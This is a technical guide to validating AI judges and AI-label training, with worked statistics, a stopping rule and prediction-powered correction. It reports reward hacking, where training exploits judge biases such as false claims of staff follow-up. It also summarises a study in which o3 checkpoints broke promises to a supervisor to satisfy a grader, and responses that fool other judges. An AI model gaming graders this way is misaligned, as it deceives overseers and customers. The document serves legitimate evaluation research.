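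Judging research is even harder. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose the better of two AI safety proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang repeated the test that November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* and found two newer models near chance and one below it. These results suggest that newer models were no better at this task, even though they were much stronger at others. They don't show that judges got worse, because a score of 60% on only 92 pairs is barely distinguishable from guessing.

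Limited competence and self-preference can also occur together. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own research. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. A judge with this bias would approve replacing better human work with its own.

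Adding judges has limited benefit because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on items each labelled by 100 people, and found that the nine together provided about as much information as two independent judges.

When Arena's panel of 12 judges was unanimous, voters agreed with it 60.6% of the time, which is consistent with this but harder to interpret. If a single voter sides with the majority 67% of the time, the unanimous panel picked the majority's choice in about 81% of cases. The 81% would be lower if voters were more united on these comparisons. Either way, the panel would be wrong in a substantial share of cases even when unanimous.

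Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a study of 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. A panel of eight models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as a panel of two or three human reviewers would. But the eight reviews together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers found. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones. The study gave no credit for valid concerns that only the models raised, so it may understate their value as reviewers.

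AICET found that a veto caught faults better than a majority vote, so a person should look at any output that even a few of the judges flag.

The company can test the judge's competence by planting errors. It copies a few hundred good replies, puts a wrong delivery date in each, and counts how often the judge rates the altered copy lower. It should do the same for a false statement about fees, a missing step, and any other fault that the change might introduce. If the judge misses most of the wrong dates, the company can give it the delivery record. If that doesn't help, people must check the replies that contain dates.

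### Customers whose preferences differ from the majority's

A judge can predict most customers well and still be wrong about a particular group, as Omar and colleagues' results for demographic groups suggest.

In an invented example, a rewrite makes replies shorter. The effect measured by human judgments is +5 points among the 80% of customers who like short replies and −15 among the 20% who need step-by-step instructions. The overall human effect is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15 = +1, but a judge that reflects only the majority's taste predicts +5. In another country, where 30% of customers need the instructions, the human effect is −1, and the same judge still predicts +5.

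A random sample may not reveal the problem. With 1,000 votes on each version, only about 200 of each 1,000 come from the smaller group, and the standard error of the estimated effect on that group is 5 points. The company would probably notice a loss of 15 points but not one of 5. It should collect extra votes from groups that the change might affect differently, report the effect on each group separately, and weight the votes by each group's true share when it calculates the overall effect. The company can then see differences that the average would have hidden, and decide whether a gain for most customers justifies a large loss for a few.

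### Trace the error to its source

The true endpoint here is customers' preference, so the judge's preference for one version is justified only to the extent that customers share it. Researchers measuring bias in general also need an outside standard. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings to separate a judge's bias toward its own model or family from real quality, and *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses reference judgments in the same way. The company's standard is the labels of customers who don't know which version wrote the reply.

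Those labels must cover both versions' replies to the same random sample of messages. If customers label only the new version's replies and the judge turns out to be too generous, the company can't tell whether the judge is equally generous to the old version. If it is, the comparison may still be sound.

Comparing the two versions' mean residuals (customers' verdicts minus the calibration's predictions) then shows whether the judge favours one version, and splitting the residuals by feature shows which features account for the bias.

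The rewrite with wrong delivery dates had a mean residual of −5 points. Suppose 40% of the new replies state a delivery date. If the mean residual is −12.5 points for those replies and 0 for the rest, those with dates account for the whole error (0.4 × −12.5 = −5). With 1,000 labelled replies from the new version, the standard error for the 400 with dates is about 2.2 points, so a mean residual of −12.5 is unlikely to be due to chance.

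The old version's residuals help explain such a result. If its replies with dates also have a residual of −12.5, the judge overrates dates generally, and the comparison is distorted only because the new version states them more often. If the old version's residual is 0, the dates themselves have changed in some way, and someone should read those replies.

The company can split the residuals in the same way by length, layout, topic and customer group. If each version uses only one model, splitting them by model can't separate self-preference from the other differences between versions. The company can help isolate it by scoring the same labelled replies with a second judge from another model family. If the residuals differ between versions with the related judge but not with the unrelated one, relatedness is the likely cause.

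The company should choose its features before it looks at the results. If it tests ten unrelated features at the usual 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look suspicious even if the judge has no bias.

### Which comparisons carry the most risk

No study has ranked comparisons by their risk of one-sided error. The table's order, from lowest risk to highest, is the author's inference, as are the rows marked as inference. Training a system on the judge's scores is riskier than making a single comparison, because training can exploit any of these errors.

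| Comparison | Likely one-sided error | Evidence for the error | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording edit, with the same model and similar length and layout | Small, because the judge's tastes affect both versions alike | Author's inference from the formula | Compare mean residuals between versions |
| Same model, but longer replies or a new layout | Length and style | Soumik; EconoTimes | Change only the presentation and compare the judge with customers |
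| New model, with neither model related to the judge | Style, and faults that nobody has thought to look for | Author's inference | Split residuals by feature |
| Change that suits some customers better than others | The judge overlooks a minority's loss | Author's inference from Omar and colleagues' results | Collect extra votes from the affected groups |
| New model, with one of the two related to the judge | Self-preference or family preference, in either direction | Arena; Yang and colleagues; Li et al. | Add an unrelated judge and label replies from both versions |
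| AI work against human work | Preference for AI work | Xu and colleagues, for résumés; Epoch AI, for research tasks | Have people who don't know the source compare the two |
| New version does work that the judge can't check | The judge misses the new faults | *TASTE*, for research proposals; AICET, for feedback on code | Plant errors, and have people with the relevant facts or expertise label the replies |

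## Validate a judge that supplies training labels

When a company trains a system on a judge's labels, the judge helps change the system as well as measure the change. Suppose the support company wants to train its assistant on judge verdicts instead of paying customers to compare replies. It needs evidence that customers will like the trained assistant, and the judge's agreement with customers about the old assistant's replies can't provide that.

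### How AI labels train a model

*Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* usually follows these steps. Some details come from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), which compared the method with training on human labels.

1. The starting model writes two replies to each of many messages.
2. The judge compares each pair. Lee and colleagues asked for a verdict in both orders, averaged the results and kept the probabilities (such as 60% to 40%), not just the winner.
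3. A reward model learns from these labels to score single replies. If it gives two replies the scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that the first wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the judge's labels.
4. The starting model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure that distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every reply the same probability.

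Some methods don't use a reward model. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the model being trained so that the replies the judge preferred become more likely relative to those it rejected. The judge can also score each new reply during training, often against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used rubrics this way for medicine and science.

Using a reward model adds a second substitution to check, because the reward model replaces the judge and the judge replaces customers. The reward model can also become less accurate over time, because it was trained on the starting model's replies and the new model's replies increasingly differ from them.

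### Why training finds the judge's errors

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise. Training raises this sum, so if exploiting the bias is easier than improving the reply, the score will rise mainly through bias.

Suppose the judge overrates replies that falsely claim a colleague is already working on the problem. Only 1% of the old assistant's replies make this claim, so a validation sample of 500 contains about five of them, and they barely lower the judge's measured agreement with customers. The company then has the old assistant write 16 replies to each message and sends the one that the judge scores highest. If the judge always ranks a reply with the false claim first, the claim appears in 15% of the replies sent (1 − 0.99¹⁶). With 100 replies to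 choose from, it appears in 63%. Reinforcement learning can raise this share further, because each round starts from a model that already makes the claim more often.

A drug can't exploit its surrogate in this way, because chemists fix the molecule before the trial begins.

Even a small gap in a judge's knowledge can lead a model to refuse new questions that it could answer correctly. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models in 814 runs to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge rewarded a single wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question only. But when one judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, the model refused 98% of new questions of that type. It could still answer 94% correctly when "I don't know" was blocked. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not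 reveal the loss, so a company should also report results by topic.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how well its labels will train a model. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisers, each on labels from a different version of a judge's prompt. The reward model from the first version matched human preferences more often (77.9% against 74.2%), but people preferred the second summariser's output 59% of the time. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also found that the most accurate judge on static tests need not be the best one to train with.

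### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model continues to train against a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against those smaller models.

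The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold reward R, measured from zero at the start, followed these curves:

choosing the best of n replies: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), half the distance at which the gain returns to zero. For reinforcement learning, it is at about 37% of the corresponding distance (1/e, with natural logarithms).

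Since the gold reward fell, some errors must have been worse than simple random noise. Gao and colleagues show that if a score equals the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for the score still raises the true reward, but by less than the score suggests. The gain shrinks by a factor of the same form as the one Persson and colleagues found for noisy answers.

More labels and larger reward models gave higher gold rewards, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL divergence penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. These results come from a simulation with perfectly consistent labels, so the shape of the curve is more useful to a company than its numbers.

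Later work found similar curves with other training methods and judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve to direct preference training, using GPT-4's verdicts as the ground truth, so leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, training with a fine-tuned reasoning judge gave better results than training with the ordinary version of that judge in a short run, but worse results in a long one. The model trained with the fine-tuned judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501, by which step the model trained with the ordinary judge was at 542.

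Some researchers update the reward during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) corrects the reward model as the trained model changes, which raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds new criteria to the rubric and gained up to 8 points on automatic benchmarks. But an AI judge scored the comparisons behind the win rates in the first paper and some of the benchmarks in the second, so neither result shows that people would notice an improvement.

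### What happened when people judged the results

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic on 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labeled by people and 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labeled by an AI model applying written principles. Crowdworkers then compared 24 snapshots from different stages of several training runs. They rated the models trained with AI labels less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels alone.

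The comparison was not quite fair to the human labels, which were collected when workers often rewarded evasive answers. The workers who compared the snapshots were instead told to prefer answers that explained their objections. Some of the AI labels' advantage may therefore come from asking the judge a better question. Bai and colleagues also saw over-optimisation, with models trained for too long becoming harsh or adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

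Lee and colleagues made a more direct comparison a year later. For each of three tasks, they trained one model on AI labels and another on human labels, and people compared each with the starting model.

| Result according to people | AI labels | Human labels | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the starting model | 71% | 73% | – |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate against the starting model | 63% | 64% | – |
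| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless replies | 88% | 76% | 64% |

In direct comparisons, the model trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. Both trained summarisers wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and people tend to prefer longer ones. Adjusting for length reduced their win rates to 59% and 61%, and reduced the AI-label model's win rate in the direct comparison to 47%.

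This is good evidence that AI labels can train a model about as well as human labels. It is weaker evidence about how long training can safely continue, because people saw only one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each run. The researchers had chosen that checkpoint using the reward model, an AI judge, and a dozen examples they read themselves. For summaries, adding AI labels to the human ones brought no improvement (71% against 74%, a difference that chance could explain).

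In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether researchers can use simulated labels to find the best training method before paying for human ones. They ran several methods twice, once with AI models supplying the training labels and evaluating the results, and once with people doing both. The two rankings of eleven systems had a correlation of 0.98. Excluding the systems they hadn't trained themselves lowered the correlation to 0.94 and left six models, only four of which had learned from preference labels.

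Their simulator imitated human inconsistency by using 13 annotators and randomly reversing a quarter of the labels. It ranked methods well but was bad for training a model that people liked. The table gives each trained model's win rate against an older OpenAI model, as judged by people. The models were trained with the same reinforcement-learning method but different labels.

| Labels used for training | Human win rate |
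|---|---|
| Human labels | 55% |
| One consistent GPT-4 judge | 50% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| The simulator with 13 annotators and noise | 43% |

GPT-4's labels produced about half the gain that human labels did. When people supplied the labels and judged the results, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. When GPT-4 did both, win rates did not fall, so a team relying on GPT-4 would have trained for too long. Even so, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses one simulator of human feedback both to train models and to evaluate them.

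A more recent human evaluation is encouraging but small. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) trained a model on automated rewards and had non-expert annotators compare it blind with the starting model. The annotators' majority verdict favoured the trained model in 50.7% of comparisons and the starting model in 8.7%. The majority verdict of four AI judges favoured the trained model in 63.3% and the starting model in 13.3%. If a tie counts as half a win, the trained model's win rate is 71% with people and 75% with the judges, so the judges exaggerated the gain only slightly. The study did not train a model on human labels, so it is unknown whether they would have worked better.

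*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) tested its evaluation judge on the kind of responses the judge had to score. The three researchers rated 150 responses from all 11 of their models without knowing which model or training step had produced each one. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.786 against 0.807 on a chance-corrected scale). This supports using the judge to track harm during those training runs, but it doesn't validate the separate judge that supplied the reward.

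### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model can also learn to predict what the judge rewards and produce it. The judge's scores then depend on the model's predictions as well as on the judge's errors.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used early and late checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

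Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that would have let it finish a coding task. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

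The researchers found the same trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when its preference conflicted with that of users or leadership. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they probably hadn't just become more responsive to any new document. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and the method usually identified that party.

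The evidence comes from a single run, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. The grader scored code, not conversation, so the study doesn't show that training on a preference judge has the same effect. But it does give a reason to distrust good behaviour that people have checked only on requests like those in the training data. Some of the human comparisons should use ordinary customer messages of kinds not used in training, with nothing to suggest a test.

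### Two runs that differ only in their labels

The most informative test is to train one model on AI labels and another on human labels, keep everything else the same, and have people compare the results. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used this design to compare two sets of labels for medical calculations. Both runs used the same base model, prompts and reward rule, and the researchers scored the trained models against physicians' answers to 50 questions.

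The support company could proceed as follows.

1. It fixes the starting model, the training method, the settings and the training messages. It sets aside other messages for testing.
2. The starting model writes 10,000 pairs of replies. The judge labels every pair, and so do customers who can see the delivery record. Both answer the same question, which avoids the mismatch in *Constitutional AI*.
3. The company trains one model on each set of labels. It saves four checkpoints per run at points chosen in advance, the last of them well beyond where it expects to stop, so that any decline has time to appear.
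4. New customers compare replies from the starting model and from every checkpoint with the fixed baseline replies, blind and in random order.
5. The company picks the best checkpoint of each run and has customers compare the two directly on fresh messages. Fresh messages matter because the checkpoint with the highest score was probably also a little lucky.

Before starting, the company should decide how much worse it will allow the model trained on AI labels to be. If the limit is a 47% win rate in the direct comparison and the two models are in fact equal, the company needs about 2,200 votes for an 80% chance of ruling out a lower win rate.

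Using equal numbers of human and AI labels compares their quality. In practice the company would probably buy many more AI labels, so it may want a third run with a larger set. *ABC-Align* (2026) points out that extra labels don't average out a judge's systematic errors, so the larger set may still not help much. A mixture of human and AI labels also needs its own run.

Training involves chance, so two runs on identical labels can produce models with different win rates. Repeating each run at least once shows how large that difference is. Without a repeat, a gap of a few points between the two models could be due to chance alone.

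The run on human labels is an imperfect standard. Human labels also produced over-optimisation in AlpacaFarm, possibly because annotators were inconsistent, and the flattering GPT-4o update suggests that users' ratings can mislead training too. If customers' labels reflect settled preferences as little as Ghafouri and colleagues fear, the run on AI labels may match the run on human labels only because both went badly. The starting model's win rate guards against this, since a useful run must at least beat it.

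### When to stop training

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to notice over-optimisation during a training run. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the model's responses to new kinds of request. A growing gap between the two judges' scores suggests over-optimisation. A fixed bias in either judge can't make the gap grow, because it shifts all of that judge's scores by the same amount.

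If the company uses customers in place of the second judge, it should compare their win rate with the one that the first judge's gain predicts. In its past rewrites, a judge effect of +6 points has corresponded to a human effect of about +3, so the two curves would separate even if nothing were wrong. The figures in this table are invented.

| Training step | Judge's win rate | Customers' win rate, predicted | Customers' win rate, actual | Shortfall (points) |
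|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | – | 50% | – |
| 200 | 58% | 53% | 53% | 0 |
| 400 | 64% | 56% | 55% | 1 |
| 600 | 70% | 59% | 52% | 7 |
| 800 | 76% | 62% | 47% | 15 |

With 1,000 votes per checkpoint, the standard error of the shortfall is about 2.2 points if the predictions are accurate. At step 600, the fall in customers' win rate from 55% to 52% could easily be chance, but the 7-point shortfall is three standard errors from zero, so it gives a clear warning earlier than the decline does.

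A reasonable rule is to stop as soon as the shortfall exceeds 5 points and return to the last checkpoint before that. A checkpoint triggers this rule about 1% of the time if there is no true shortfall and about 80% of the time if the true shortfall is 7 points. The company should also stop if customers' win rate clearly falls, regardless of the judge's scores.

Plotting the reward model's average score as well helps show which model is failing. If that score climbs while the judge's win rate stalls, the reward model no longer matches the judge on the new replies, and the company can retrain it on judge labels for them. If the score and the win rate both rise but customers' preferences show no gain, the judge is at fault, and retraining the reward model on more of its verdicts would repeat the error.

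### The cost, and what cheaper tests miss

The design needs 10,000 human labels for training, 9,000 votes for the starting model and eight checkpoints, and about 2,200 for the final comparison. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers roughly 30 cents per comparison, and at that price the 21,200 judgments would cost about $6,400. At the $16 per judgment that *JudgmentBench* estimated for professionals, they would cost about $340,000. Repeating both runs adds 8,000 checkpoint votes.

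For a small model, computing adds little to the cost of the test. Most of Dubois and colleagues' methods took less than two hours on one machine with eight processors, and *Autorubric* (2026) spent about $12 on judge scores for a run of 50 steps. For a very large model, the second training run may cost more than all the human votes, so a company could run the full test on a smaller model first. The result would be only partial evidence about the large model, which may find errors in the judge that the small one can't.

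The simplest shortcut is to skip training a model on human labels and compare the model trained on AI labels only with the starting model. This shows whether training helped, but not how much worse the model is than one trained on human labels. In AlpacaFarm, the model trained on GPT-4's labels would have passed this check, since it scored 50% and the starting model scored 44%, but nobody would have known that training on human labels reaches 55%.

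A company can also ask people about only the final checkpoint. If they like it, the company can use it, but won't learn whether an earlier checkpoint was better or how close the run came to a decline. If they don't like it, the company can't tell whether the labels were bad from the start or the run went on too long.

Replacing people with a second AI judge saves the most money but loses the most information. A second judge can catch some of the first judge's errors. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) trains agents that keep thinking while a conversation goes on, and a judge from another model family reversed the new method's apparent advantage for all seven models tested. The first judge had largely rewarded visible reasoning and a familiar style. But Liu and colleagues found that training with a reasoning judge can produce responses that also deceive other AI judges, including those used in the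 popular benchmark Arena-Hard. A second judge is therefore useful for frequent, cheap checks between human ones, but finding no problem is only weak evidence that the first judge is reliable.

Before paying for training, the company can stress-test the judge with best-of-n selection. The old assistant writes sets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 replies to each message, the judge picks one reply from each set, and customers compare the picks with the baseline. If the picks' win rate among customers stops rising or falls as the sets grow, while their win rate according to the judge keeps rising, the judge already fails under mild selection pressure. Collecting 1,000 votes per set size at 30 cents each costs about $1,200. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because selection can exploit only the judge's errors that the old assistant's replies already trigger occasionally, while training can teach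 the new assistant to make claims that the old one never made.

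## Correct the judge with a sample of human labels

The support company can use its judge without assuming that the judge's labels are accurate. The judge labels every comparison, customers label a random sample, and the company uses the difference between the two on that sample to correct the judge's total. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the trade-off between a small set of human labels, which gives a noisy estimate, and a large set of judge labels, which gives a biased one. Combining them can give an estimate that is right on average, however biased the judge is, and more precise than one from the human labels alone.

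### The corrected estimate

Suppose the judge prefers the new version's reply to the baseline reply on 58% of 10,000 messages. A customer and the judge both compare the replies to 300 other messages, drawn at random from the same traffic.

| | Customer prefers the reply | Customer prefers the baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers the reply | 132 | 39 | 171 (57%) |
| Judge prefers the baseline | 21 | 108 | 129 (43%) |
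| Total | 153 (51%) | 147 (49%) | 300 |

The judge agrees with the customers on 240 of the 300 messages (80%), but its win rate for the new version is 6 points too high. The company subtracts those 6 points from the judge's result on the large set:

corrected win rate = 58% + (51% − 57%) = 52%

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, a name that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023. Let N be the number of messages that only the judge labels and n the number that both label. With S for the judge's verdict and Y for the customer's, as before, the estimate is

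corrected win rate = (average of S over N) + (average of Y − S over n)

Both sets are random samples of the same traffic, so the judge's bias, which appears in the two averages with opposite signs, cancels on average. The company doesn't need to know what causes the bias, and it doesn't need the surrogacy or comparability assumptions, because the human labels come from the comparison it wants to measure.

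The two sets are independent, so their variances add:

variance = Var(S) / N + Var(Y − S) / n

The difference Y − S is +1 on 21 messages, −1 on 39 and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.06² = 0.196. The total variance is therefore 0.244/10,000 + 0.196/300, and its square root, the standard error, is 2.6 points. The 300 customer votes alone would give 51% with a standard error of 2.9 points.

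That is a small gain from 10,000 judge verdicts, and a million would barely increase it, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's bias on 300 messages.

### Give the judge the right weight

The company can do better by giving the judge less weight. The judge's win rate was 58% on the large set and 57% on the small one, which suggests that the 300 messages happened to be slightly unfavourable to the new version. The simple correction adds this whole point to the customers' 51%. But a judge that is wrong on a fifth of messages is only a partial guide to how unlucky the sample was, so the company should add only part of it:

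weighted estimate = 51% + λ × (58% − 57%)

The weight that minimises the variance is

λ = Cov(S, Y) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(S)]

In the example, λ is 0.149/(1.03 × 0.245) = 0.59. The estimate becomes 51.6%, with a standard error of 2.3 points. The company could also use the 300 messages to calibrate the judge. In those messages, customers prefer 77% of the replies that the judge prefers and 16% of the others. Applying these rates to the judge's 10,000 verdicts gives the same 51.6%.

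The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the customers'. The human labels are worth as much as a larger number of human labels without a judge:

effective number of labels = n / [1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)]

With ρ² = 0.364, combining the 300 human labels with the judge's verdicts gives an estimate about as precise as 460 human labels would give alone. Whether this gain is worth the cost depends on the price of a human label. At a tenth of a cent each, 10,000 judge verdicts cost $10. The extra 160 human labels would cost about $13 at 8.3 cents each, or about $2,600 at $16 each.

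Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to test when adding a judge helps. At a ρ² of 0.4, adding the judge was equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels. Below 0.2, the gain was too small to rely on. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each version and refuses to calculate a correction from fewer than 15, because with so few labels the method can do worse than using the human labels alone.

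### Choose the messages at random, for both versions

The correction fails if the company picks the labelled messages for convenience. Suppose customers label only messages on which the judge preferred the baseline. They prefer the new version's reply on 16% of these and the judge prefers it on none, so the gap is +16 points and the "corrected" win rate is 74%.

The company can sample some messages more often than others if it sets each message's chance of selection in advance, never sets it to zero, and weights the labels accordingly. Choosing what to label next based on earlier votes is harder to correct for. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of the method to AI evaluation assume that sampling does not depend on the votes. That paper extends the method to rankings in which earlier votes influence which models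 people compare next.

The company must also keep the correction sample separate from the examples it used to improve the judge's prompt. If engineers adjusted the prompt until the judge agreed with the human labels on those examples, the judge will seem more accurate on them than on other messages, and a correction based on them will be too small. Arawjo counts even informal changes as adjustments, such as rewording the prompt after reading a few disagreements.

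To estimate the effect of a change, the company has to correct the judge's scores for both versions. In the earlier example, the judge gave the old version 52% and customers gave it 50%. If the company corrected only the new version's score, it would compare a corrected 52% with the old version's uncorrected 52% and see no gain, although the human effect is +2 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction that suits one model may not suit the other.

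Comparing versions also takes more labels. With 300 human labels on each version, the difference between the weighted estimates has a standard error of 3.3 points, so a human effect of +3 points would be too small to detect reliably. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the company would need about 4,400 human labels on each version without the judge, or about 2,800 with a very large number of judge verdicts. Labelling both versions' replies to the same messages can reduce these numbers, because some messages are hard for both versions.

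### A false finding despite good agreement

Researchers often check that a judge agrees well with people and then run their statistical tests on its raw scores. Arawjo shows how this can go wrong, using 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo then had six AI judges, each from a different provider, score the same essays and averaged their scores.

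On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the judges' average had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human raters, which counts as "substantial agreement" on a common scale. Yet a test on the judges' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The judges had scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high on a five-point scale and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low. After correction with the 120 human-scored essays, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples, and 5% of them produced a false finding, as expected for a test at the 5% level.

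Higher agreement does not reliably prevent false findings. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. When a judge has little noise, even a small bias is easy to detect and shows up in the test as a real difference. With yes-or-no verdicts, false findings became rarer as kappa rose, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced them about 37% of the time.

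### Why the saving is limited

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how many human labels such a correction can save. For yes-or-no verdicts and random sampling, no unbiased method can make n human labels worth more than n/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone, even with unlimited judge verdicts. The weighted estimate reaches this limit, so no other unbiased method can improve on it.

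They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's agreement with the correct verdicts is at least 50% and no higher than the score of the system it evaluates. In that case, the judge can save at most half of the human labels.

To see why, suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and a judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. The judge's 100 errors are the right answers it rejects plus the wrong answers it approves. The assistant's 100 wrong answers are the ones the judge rejects plus the ones it approves. Both totals are 100 and both include the wrong answers the judge approves, so the judge rejects exactly as many right answers as wrong ones, and half of its rejections are mistakes. At best, it rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. ρ² is then 0.44, and the human labels are worth 1.8 times their number. The factor gets close to 2 only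 when wrong answers are very rare.

High agreement between the judge and humans doesn't guarantee that using the judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. When most answers are right, much of that agreement can be due to chance, and chance matches don't help identify which answers are wrong.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on real data. When GPT-4 judged six models on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 for every model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a verdict raised the factor in every case, but the factor stayed below 2 for the strongest models. These judges are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a team uses.

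A judge can, however, save more than half of the labels if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or if the system under evaluation is weak. For instance, if the judge makes half as many errors as the system, the proven limit on label savings rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4.

The support company's comparison doesn't meet the condition either, because the new version's score is its win rate of 51% and the judge agrees with customers 80% of the time. The general limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) still applies. When both win rates are near 50%, ρ is about 1 less than twice the agreement rate, so the factor exceeds 2 only if the judge agrees with single votes more than 85% of the time.

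Noisy votes limit how many labels a judge can save. If two customers agree on a share A of messages and the win rate is near 50%, even a perfect judge has a ρ² of at most 2A − 1. Customers would therefore have to agree at least 75% of the time before any judge could save half of the labels. If they agree only 56% of the time, as people did when judging persuasiveness, a perfect judge saves at most 12%.

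### Plan the number of labels in advance

Jane Paik Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the same problem as a two-stage sample. In the first stage the judge rates every item, and in the second people rate a random part. Let N now stand for all the items, π for an item's chance of getting a human rating, and f for the human rating predicted from the judge's. The estimate is

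average over all N items of f + (1/π) × (Y − f)

where the second term counts only for items that people have rated. Dividing by π makes each rated item stand for the unrated items like it. Statisticians call an estimator of this form doubly robust, because it is valid if either the prediction or the selection probability is right. The company sets the probability itself, so a bad prediction costs precision but introduces no bias.

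Kim's planning method starts from n\*, the number of human ratings that the study would need without a judge. The company then looks for values of N and π that give the same variance:

N / n\* = 1 + (1/π − 1) × (1 − ρ²)

In Kim's example, n\* is 200 and a pilot study suggests that ρ² is 0.7. People need to rate only 65 items if the judge rates 2,000, and about 92 if it rates 400. However many items the judge rates, people need to rate at least n\* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60.

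The support company's judge has a ρ² of 0.364, so it saves fewer human votes. To match the precision of 1,000 votes on the new version, the company needs about 660 votes alongside 10,000 judge verdicts. Adding more verdicts could not reduce the number of votes below about 636.

Different kinds of message can have different sampling rates, but most teams can use a single rate. Kim considers two groups of 500 items, one with a ρ² of 0.8 and the other with 0.3, and a target of 200. The most efficient design has people rate 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. By the same formula, a single rate for both groups would require about 101. In Kim's examples, separate rates reduced the number of human ratings by up to 12.9% when the judge was very good in one group and poor in the other, but by barely 2% when the difference was moderate.

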